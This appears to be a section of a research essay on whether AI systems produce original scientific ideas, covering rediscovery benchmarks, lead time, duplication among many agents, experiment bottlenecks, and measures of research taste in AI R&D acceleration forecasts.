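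In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so finding the attack took skill that the reviewers had not matched. But here too people set the task, which was to look for weaknesses in a proposed standard.

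These results show that AI systems can produce original methods, but they are much weaker evidence that AI systems can choose original questions, partly because few people have tested this. AI companies have good reason to pick famous problems, whose importance they don't have to explain. A proof of an unfamiliar conjecture posed by a machine would attract much less attention, even if the conjecture were good.

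Proving a theorem involves choosing smaller questions. For example, someone had to ask whether a chain of theta lifts could imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros, and Claude supplied part of the answer. Such a question is worth asking if it helps prove the theorem. But there is no such test for which theorems are worth proving, and researchers often disagree about that for years.

Mathematics also makes original methods easier to find, because a proof checker can reject a bad argument without any experiment. A system can try many strange ideas and keep the rare one that works. This fits Shalyt and colleagues' remark that novelty is easy to find in a large enough search space. The models in the survey of preprint authors had no way to test their hypotheses, so the sensible choice was to offer the idea most likely to be true, which is usually a conventional one. The 936 agents could run experiments,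 but no experiment could show whether a new concept would be useful to their field.

These cases also differed in effort and model ability. Bao and colleagues asked older models for hypotheses from a short description, while Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for weeks. The contrast between conventional ideas in science and surprising ones in mathematics may therefore come partly from how much work and human guidance went into each idea. The Epoch results suggest that better models alone do not remove this contrast, although one organization's tasks are a small sample.

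Rediscovery scores probably understate how original an AI system's methods can be when those methods are easy to check. If a system had proposed the strange new code in January 2026 and been scored against only human papers, the proposal would probably have counted as a miss. The scores are more likely to overstate a system's ability to choose questions, because many of these tests give it the question, or give it papers chosen with hindsight.

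### Who discovered the repeat pattern?

A dispute in biology shows that originality is hard to judge when the system has more say in what to look for. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. There, Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. A system that picks out one pattern from millions of DNA sequences as worth investigating comes closer to choosing a question than a system that proves a given conjecture.

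Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before and that it resembled the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Critics objected that earlier research partly overlapped with the result and that the company had overstated it. In a widely shared post that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, a biologist argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

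The history of CRISPR supports that objection. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, and it took many people another 25 years to find out what the repeats were for and turn them into a gene-editing tool. Even if the new pattern is as important as Anthropic's comparison suggests, the agents have so far done the equivalent of noticing the repeats.

The critics also disagree with Anthropic about what counts as a discovery. AI companies tend to present their systems as discoverers rather than instruments like a microscope. Here the agents relied on people who had identified the enzyme and built the sequence libraries, and the agents depend on others to find out what the pattern does. Human discoverers also rely on earlier work and colleagues, so this alone is no reason to deny the agents credit. MIT Technology Review Japan accepts that narrowing down a huge number of candidates is valuable,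 but wants clearer standards for calling the result a discovery.

The objection about earlier research matters more for originality. If the pattern was already known in substance, the agents' result is a rediscovery, as ambiguous as any other. If it was new, its value still depends on its function. A proof checker could confirm the Riemann proof within a day, but only experiments can show whether the agents picked a pattern worth studying or just an unusual one.

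## What rediscovery scores imply for the pace of automated science

Even if the sceptics are right that AI systems can find only the next steps a field was about to take, science could still speed up, because most human research also moves in short steps and AI could make them faster. How much it speeds up depends largely on factors that a rediscovery score doesn't measure, such as how early each finding arrives and whether anyone has time to test it.

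### What it is worth to know something sooner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the value of a discovery is what people gain by having the information earlier than they otherwise would, which can be much less than the value of the information itself. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, adds that solving a problem early also frees the person who would have solved it later to work on something else, and that this work counts toward the discovery's value too.

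If a new treatment saves 1,000 lives a year and doctors would eventually have had it anyway, a system that brings it forward by three months saves 250 lives, and one that brings it forward by twenty years saves 20,000. Probably only the first system would score well on a rediscovery test, because most tests check only papers from the next few months or years.

Counting lead time therefore widens the gap between generators A and B, assuming that all the findings are equally useful. If A's six hits each come three months early, they add up to a year and a half of lead time. If B's five neglected ideas each come twenty years early, they add up to a hundred years.

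Some well-known AI results had little lead time. The answerability paper appeared a year after the GPT-5 agent's training data ended, so the agent could have sped up that finding by at most a year, minus the time needed for experiments. Co-Scientist's explanation of the stolen tails didn't speed up the discovery, because the laboratory already had the answer. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have a short lead time, if Alessandro Masullo's earlier draft is correct.

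Bostrom adds that a slightly earlier answer matters only if somebody will use it immediately, and he repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows a mathematician could have done something important and didn't. The joke is unfair to mathematics, because other sciences often rely on tools that mathematicians developed with no use in mind, and it is hard to predict which result will become urgent.

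Short lead times can also add up when each finding depends on the one before. If people need a year for each of 80 successive findings, they reach the last one after 80 years. If AI cuts each step to nine months, the last finding arrives after 60 years, even though no step is skipped. Summed over all 80 findings, the lead time is 810 years, compared with 20 years for 80 unrelated findings that each arrive three months early. The urn model has the same kind of dependence, since each colour that appears for the first time makes new colours available.

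Someone who thinks rediscovery scores measure only a sense of where a field is heading can still expect a large acceleration, if AI can take many steps in a row. Scientists expect some acceleration. For OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), 250 of them imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is a forecast, not evidence that AI has sped anything up yet.

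### Many systems and the same next paper

Extra research effort adds less when people do the same work twice. The economist Charles Jones allows for this in a well-known equation for the growth of knowledge:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The power λ is 1 if every extra researcher adds as much as the last one, and lower if their work overlaps. The power φ describes how past findings affect the rate of new ones. If φ is 0.5, a field that knows four times as much makes discoveries twice as fast with the same effort, because old findings open the way to new ones. If φ is −0.5, such a field makes them half as fast, because the easy ones have already been made.

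Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives rising research effort as one reason why US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years. Jones also suggests that AI could eventually replace people as researchers. That could enormously increase research effort, L, but the effect on output depends on λ. A hundredfold rise in effort multiplies output by 100 if λ is 1, by 10 if it is 0.5, and by only about 3 if it is 0.25.

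Overlap lowers λ. Suppose a field has 1,000 possible next steps, and 100 researchers each pick one at random. They make about 95 different findings, because a few of them pick the same step. If 10,000 AI agents do the same, they find practically all 1,000 steps. That is 10.5 times the output for 100 times the effort, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. If the agents all choose from the same 300 most predictable steps, they find only those 300, about 3.2 times the researchers' output, and λ falls to 0.25.

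A high rediscovery score makes the second case more likely. Two systems with perfect scores on PreScience would write the same papers, so running the second would add nothing. The 300 predictable steps are also the ones people were most likely to take soon, so their lead times would be short. By contrast, counts of multiple discovery suggest that human researchers duplicate a finding only 2% to 3% of the time, perhaps because they differ in training, equipment and colleagues.

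Many scientists already get ideas from the same source. OpenAI reports that 68% of the 1,819 academic ChatGPT users it studied used it to develop research ideas. In the full report, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists who were still exploring directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, while those working on a specific question usually supplied it themselves and asked for help refining or judging it. Asking what to investigate carries more risk of overlap, since thousands of people may be asking one model for the next step in their field.

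The largest study of whether AI narrows what scientists study mostly covers older AI technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots, and identified 310,957. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose careers had started similarly, to account for the possibility that productive people are quicker to adopt AI.

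The results were less encouraging for the sciences as a whole. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a list of 768 numbers and measured how widely batches of papers were spread out. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Scientists who built on the same AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues found that the most likely cause was the availability of data, since AI methods work best where data is plentiful. Funding and a topic's earlier popularity explained almost none of the pattern.

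The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so it does not mean that the range of science as a whole has shrunk by a twentieth. Nobody knows how many findings are missed because of such a narrowing. A modest loss of range might be worth accepting in exchange for three times as many papers, if the papers are good. The study is better evidence about incentives. James Evans, a co-author, told the American radio station WKMS (2026) that if everyone lets AI suggest their research directions, it becomes "a kind of a public goods problem". Each scientist gains citations by going where AI works well, but the field as a whole narrows.

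### A simulated year of papers

A rediscovery test measures one research step that starts from papers people wrote. In a chain of 80 steps, an automated system would have to start nearly all of them from its own results, so errors would build up. If each step has a 95% chance of being sound and nobody checks any of them, the chance that all 80 are sound is 1.7%.

Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of such steps in AI research six times, each time starting from the real literature of October 2024. On each simulated day, their software drew a realistic number of new papers and a team size for each. It then picked likely co-authors and earlier papers for each team to build on, and GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract. The new papers joined the literature, so later ones could build on them.

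Each month they sampled 100 generated papers and compared each one with its ten nearest neighbours. Papers that resembled others from the same month lowered the diversity score, and papers that resembled earlier work lowered the novelty score. They did the same with real papers drawn from pools of the same size.

The generated papers were less diverse than the real ones throughout. They also became less novel as the year went on when Ajith and colleagues compared them with the growing record, which included earlier generated papers. Their novelty hardly fell when compared with the literature as it stood at the start.

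The two comparisons show that GPT-5 was repeating its own earlier abstracts, not rewriting old human papers. Its abstracts grew more similar to one another but stayed about as far from the original literature, whereas rewriting would have brought them closer to it. GPT-5 seems to have started from that literature each time and moved about the same distance away, mostly in the same few directions. If each abstract had built on the last, they would have moved steadily farther from the literature.

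The argument that short steps add up to the chain of 80 findings works only if each step starts where the last one ended, but the simulated papers seem to have repeated much of the same work. A single-paper score cannot reveal this problem, because the tester supplies a new human starting point each time.

GPT-5 itself probably made the generated papers similar, since the teams and earlier papers that the software chose as inputs were more varied than real ones. The method for choosing them was crude, though. In a separate test, the real team had built on only about 5% of the earlier papers that the method ranked highest.

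The simulation also left out experiments. GPT-5 only wrote abstracts, so no generated paper could report an unexpected result. In real research, a failed probe or an odd measurement sends people in a new direction, as when Lavi and colleagues found that an encouraging earlier result did not carry over to unfamiliar datasets. Systems that run their own experiments, like the 936 agents, might repeat themselves less. GPT-5 is also a generation old, and nobody has published the same simulation with a current model.

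### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If experiments keep a chain of findings on course, the speed of experiments limits the speed of the chain. The effect is simple to calculate. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into finding the idea, and let AI do that part k times faster:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

For a project with two months of looking for an idea and ten months of testing it, s, the share of time spent looking, is one sixth. If AI found the idea instantly, the project would still take ten months instead of twelve, a speed-up of 1.2. Tenfold faster experiments would shorten it to three months, a speed-up of 4.

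Scientists have begun to notice this limit. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain with records of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

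In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A quarter of seven saved hours is an hour and three quarters, so the gain is smaller but still real. The survey has weaknesses. Google did much of the survey work, the answers are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

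A growing backlog shows that ideas are arriving faster than they are being tested, but not that the ideas are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the ideas' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. A system with a good sense of where a field is heading but no insight would also produce many plausible hypotheses.

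Automated laboratories would relieve the pressure, but so far they handle a narrow range of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that most of the experiments they can run are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time however well they are planned, such as a trial that follows patients for five years. Codreanu expects faster progress in fields that can test their ideas on a computer, although they too need computing power and good data. This fits the record so far, as the most impressive AI results have come from mathematics, where a proof checker can test them.

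When tests are scarce, choosing among ideas matters more than producing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders and policymakers is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A laboratory that can test only ten of a hundred hypotheses has to choose which ten, and Codreanu thinks AI could help by scoring the hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value.

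Skill at rediscovery would be a risky guide to which hypotheses a laboratory should test. A system trained to predict publications would favour the hypotheses that other laboratories were about to test, and testing those gains the least time. The ranking might still raise the share of experiments that succeed, since published ideas are probably better than average. But the laboratory would be using its few tests on answers it could have read in a journal a few months later.

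### How scientists adjust to a limited AI

The effect on science also depends on what people do when AI takes over the research steps closest to existing knowledge. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models this economically. It assumes roughly what the sceptics believe, that AI can fill gaps between known results but can't reach beyond them. For example, if researchers know a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100.

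The model places all possible questions along a line. The uncertainty about an unanswered question is

σ² = d(X − d) / X

where X is the distance between the two nearest known answers and d is the distance to one of them. For the drug, X is 40. At 20 milligrams the uncertainty is 7.5, and at 30 milligrams, the middle of the gap, it reaches its maximum of 10. Doctors who tolerate an uncertainty of 8 would use the drug at 20 milligrams but not at 30. A capable AI tool removes the uncertainty across the whole gap, so they can use every dose in it.

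Scientists in the model earn more when their findings improve such decisions more. Distant questions are more valuable but harder to answer, and without AI, scientists stay closer to existing knowledge than would be best for society. For example, a scientist without AI might choose a question six units from the nearest known answer. If AI can fill only a two-unit gap, the scientist ignores it and still chooses six. If it can fill five units, the scientist chooses five, so that AI can answer everything in between. If it can fill ten, the scientist chooses ten. Gans calls this working "to the AI". The distances are illustrative, but the model's main result is that moderately capable AI can make research less ambitious, while more capable AI makes it more ambitious.

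Gans regards even the step back to a slightly less novel finding as an efficiency gain, because that finding now settles every question in the gap. On this account, AI with no insight of its own can still lead to bolder science by making it worthwhile for people to work further from existing knowledge. However, the model has only one representative scientist, so it leaves out the duplication that could occur in a real field if many scientists stepped back to the same place.

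There are signs of the middle case. About half the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions with Claude found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. People would use any tool that way, so this alone does not show that scientists have changed their questions to suit AI. The recent proofs in mathematics cast doubt on the assumption that AI only fills gaps. If that assumption fails in other fields too, scientists will be deciding which questions to leave to AI, a choice the model barely covers.

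### Telling systems to spread out

Duplication seems easy to fix by having the systems work on different things. A company with 10,000 agents can assign each one a problem and let it see what the others have done. In the example of 1,000 next steps, dividing them up would raise the number of findings from 300 to 1,000 and bring λ back up to about 0.5.

Getting one model to approach problems in different ways may be harder than giving it different problems. The simulated year suggests that varied starting papers are not enough, and some of the 936 agents converged on an early leader once they could see one another's scores. The problem may shrink as models improve, since the reasoning models in Bao and colleagues' study produced more varied hypotheses than the older kind of model.

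Artiles and colleagues got better results by changing how they ranked ideas. When they gave moderate weight to avoiding existing authors, they got more hits on new combinations but far fewer hits overall. A developer who cared only about the rediscovery score would have lowered that weight. Developers who train systems to raise such scores may be making the duplication worse.

Coordination is also easiest inside one organisation. Nobody assigns different problems to the thousands of scientists who separately ask the same chatbot what to investigate, and rival companies have reasons to keep their plans secret. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day, so at least one of them spent effort on a theorem that the other would have proved anyway. The second proof still has some value because it uses a different method and gives a different bound, but it did not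 get the theorem proved any sooner.

Even with perfect coordination, 10,000 agents can make at most 1,000 findings if only 1,000 next steps are within reach. To use the other 9,000 agents, the field has to test those findings and move on to the steps they make possible, or find agents that can take longer steps.

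## What rediscovery scores imply for AI speeding up AI research

Progress in AI can speed up AI research itself, because a better model can help build the next one. The field also runs almost entirely on computers, so a laboratory can test most ideas without waiting for animals or patients, though it does have to wait for computing power. As AI agents take over the coding, experiments become the scarce resource, and progress depends on how much a laboratory learns from each one.

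Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research include the quality of ideas as "research taste". *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from fewer of them. A researcher with twice an expert's taste gets as much from 1,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip that runs these experiments, as the expert gets from 2,000. The paper also quotes a claim from the scenario *AI 2027* that without better choice of experiments, hardware shortages and delays would soon bring sharply diminishing returns.

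### The taste input in one forecast

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025, forecasts when AI will reach superintelligence. In the model, once AI does all the coding, the pace of progress depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves as systems become more capable. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even if nothing else gets better. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

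*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how sensitive the forecast is to the rate at which taste improves with general capability. In Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points, so a 16-point rise would increase taste elevenfold instead of fourfold. When they substituted their figure, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this result as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

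The substitution assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as the parts they did. A rediscovery score might help check that assumption. If systems got better at running experiments but hardly better at finding good directions from the literature alone, late 2028 would be too early. The CUSP results give a hint of slow progress at finding directions, since the alignment of open proposals improved only slightly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

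But the score can't be used directly in the model, because it doesn't measure speed. On PreScience, GPT-5's score exceeded that of a copied reference by about three times as much as GPT-4o's did, but nobody knows whether a laboratory using GPT-5's ideas would need a third as many experiments, half as many or the same number.

A rediscovery score also leaves out what failed ideas cost. If each experiment takes c GPU hours and a share p of ideas work, then on average

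cost of one success = c / p

If an experiment takes c = 100 GPU hours and has a p = 10% chance of success, each success takes 1,000 GPU hours on average. Raising p to 20% halves that to 500, a taste multiplier of 2. A rediscovery hit rate is an imperfect measure of p because a miss may be a good idea that nobody tried. It also doesn't reflect differences in c. A bad idea that fails within an hour wastes far less compute than one that takes 100 hours to fail, but both count as one miss.

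Finally, a rediscovery test ends before any experiment is run, so the tested system never sees a result. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the system would choose a second experiment after the first goes wrong, which is much of a researcher's skill.

### Measuring taste with experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure this part of taste directly. The model under test acts as a researcher that describes experiments but cannot write or run the code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out on a single GPU and reports back. After each report, the researcher can design another experiment, until it has used 40 GPU hours or 120 hours have passed.

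Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that the answers don't reach training data. They published an unused example, in which the goal is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

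The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach it

A model that needs 20 hours for a task that takes the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Averaged over the tasks, the multiplier was 0.03 for GPT-4 from 2023 and 0.84 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 had the highest of the 20 models, at 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The interval is wide because results vary so much between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

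Whether progress is accelerating depends on the measure. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. But the quality of the final result relative to the expert's, ignoring compute, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Over a year, doubling every 3.0 months gives a 16-fold improvement, while doubling every 14.6 months gives less than a twofold one.

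The two measures can differ partly because later gains usually take more compute than early ones. If a score rises with the fifth root of compute, raising the final score by 15% takes twice the compute, so a modest lead in quality becomes a large lead in efficiency. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two measures grew at about the same rate until December 2025. Progress may also flatten near the experts' level, which would make small improvements there look very efficient. The AI Futures Model requires a compute multiplier, so it uses the faster trend, but assuming that the quality of results improves at the same rate would be risky.

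TasteVal also gives the model its problem and, normally, a clear score to aim for. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks to see how much the score helped. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts could see the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Still, a laboratory at the frontier often has to invent its own measure of progress.

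How well AI chooses research problems remains unmeasured, and it seems hard to grade without waiting years for the outcome. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which contains 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, uses the preferences of experienced researchers instead of outcomes. Even after selecting for agreement, Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time.

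TasteVal's results on originality bear on the dispute about insight. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and sort 540 of the systems' chosen solutions into four classes. "Tuned" solutions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part that did not exist before. None of the 540 solutions was invented, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

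Of the human solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none was invented either. A model could therefore beat the experts on these tasks without an idea that would count as new. That supports the view that recombination is enough for much useful research, at least when the problem is fixed and progress is possible within 40 GPU hours. The experts were still better at telling improvements from noise, which matters for real discoveries. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

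### Predicting which of two ideas will work

A laboratory with more ideas than compute would also benefit from a system that can reject bad ideas before anyone tests them. Wen, Si and colleagues built the first benchmark for this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's tests.

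GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and able to search papers from before June 2024, picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 pairs with at least one newer idea. A laboratory that could test only one idea from each such pair would, using the model, pick the better one 77% of the time instead of 50%, and so need about a third fewer experiments to find the same number of winners. This accuracy is much closer to a taste multiplier than a rediscovery score is, though the better of two ideas may still be a poor one.

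Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than chance. This slightly understates its performance, because the test presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the right idea both times. Answering at random each time would have scored 25%.

The system outperformed human experts in a small comparison. On 45 pairs about language processing, it got 29 right (64.4%), while a majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Using the best expert on each topic would have raised the human score to 27, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only from the results. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already tested. That rules out leaked papers as the explanation, but 35 ideas are too few for a precise figure.

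Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Chance was again 25%, because an answer counted only if it was correct in both orders of the pair.

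This result is weaker evidence of forecasting than it seems, because Mule and colleagues divided the ideas within each period between training and testing, so the model learned from ideas of the same age as those it judged. On 705 pairs from other areas of AI, with results published in 2024 or later, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, no better than GPT-5's 46.0%. Versions trained to reason first did slightly better, scoring at most 49.1%. These pairs differed from the training pairs in both subject and date, so it is unclear which caused the drop. In most versions of the model, a bias towards newer ideas, which is a simple form of trend-following, also lowered accuracy on the easiest pairs.

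Jaffe and Sherburn tested a harder version of the task, in which models predict an experiment's actual score. When the best models were shown the earlier experiments in a run, their errors were already about halfway between those of a rule that repeats the last score and the error that noise makes unavoidable. All these tests start from ideas that someone else has proposed. A laboratory needs a system that can both produce good ideas and pick them out, and neither a prediction score nor a rediscovery score measures both abilities.

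### How much research AI already leads

Inside AI companies, the questions are how much of the work AI does and how much that speeds up the whole. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings and may have rated Claude's work too generously. If the same bias applied in both months, the increase would be more reliable than the 26% figure itself.

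The share of the work Claude does is different from how much it speeds up research. If its 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But people work faster on the other 74% when AI helps them. Leading a project also does not require original ideas.

According to a summary by Globaia, the evaluation group METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly from AI helping human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

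Even a good estimate of how much faster people work is hard to convert into an estimate of how much faster overall progress would be. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, interprets this as a roughly 40-fold acceleration of labour and guesses that fivefold would be enough. By the post's reading, the AI Futures Model would put the figure at around eightfold. Using a rediscovery score to estimate faster progress would add a step, because the score would first have to be converted into a productivity gain.

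### Next steps or new paradigms

How much AI progress depends on insight is disputed. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that "eureka!" moments have rarely driven AI forward. They name the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one of the few, and say such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, AI could greatly speed up its own development by taking many incremental steps that a computer can check quickly, and it would matter little if a high rediscovery score reflected only extrapolation.

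Their most relevant evidence comes from real research sessions. They picked 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won about 20% of the time. If both figures applied to Mythos Preview, the researcher would have to be off course at about two-thirds of all moments for the model to win half the time.

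Favaro and Clark also describe agents that studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

On the other side, Jaffe and Sherburn report that Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR regard the ability to propose novel ideas, not just optimise existing ones, as key to self-sustaining acceleration. If each paradigm allows a limited number of improvements, faster agents will exhaust them sooner and then have to wait for a new paradigm. Favaro and Clark describe a similar scenario, which they consider unlikely, in which scaling up does not produce the judgement of a great researcher and progress stalls until somebody finds a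 new approach.

AI could still speed up research if new paradigms kept arriving at the human pace, but they would limit the speedup, much as slow experiments do. If new paradigms account for a third of the time that progress takes, AI can make overall progress at most three times as fast.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply three quantities: how much improvements in algorithms raise capability, how much capability raises research effort, and how much research effort improves algorithms. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last. At 1.2, a 1% gain leads to gains of 1.2% and then 1.44%. At 0.8, it leads to gains of 0.8% and then 0.64%, and later gains keep shrinking toward zero.

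Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the capabilities index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the product to exceed 1. They have almost no direct evidence on this, but a rough calculation puts the current effect below the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn's figure for taste adds a second effect. If what experimental compute can achieve doubles every 4.6 points, it grows at a rate of ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.15 per point. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, the two effects together would pass the threshold for most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

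The argument about paradigms concerns the third quantity, the return to research effort, which is λ/(1 − φ) in Jones's equation. If λ is 0.5, the return is 1 when φ is 0.5, but only 1/3 if φ falls to −0.5 because the easy improvements have already been made. Measuring today's taste cannot show whether φ will fall.

Favaro and Clark's view will look stronger if AI companies keep speeding up while their best experiments still only tune, combine or modify existing methods. It will look weaker if each new improvement needs more experimental compute than the last even as the agents' taste keeps improving, or if most of the gains come from a few new ideas that people had. A rediscovery test could help settle the question by measuring which of the field's biggest past gains a trend-following baseline would have anticipated, weighting each gain by how much compute it saved.

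Much of the evidence needed for this is inside the companies. METR's researchers saw some of it, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.
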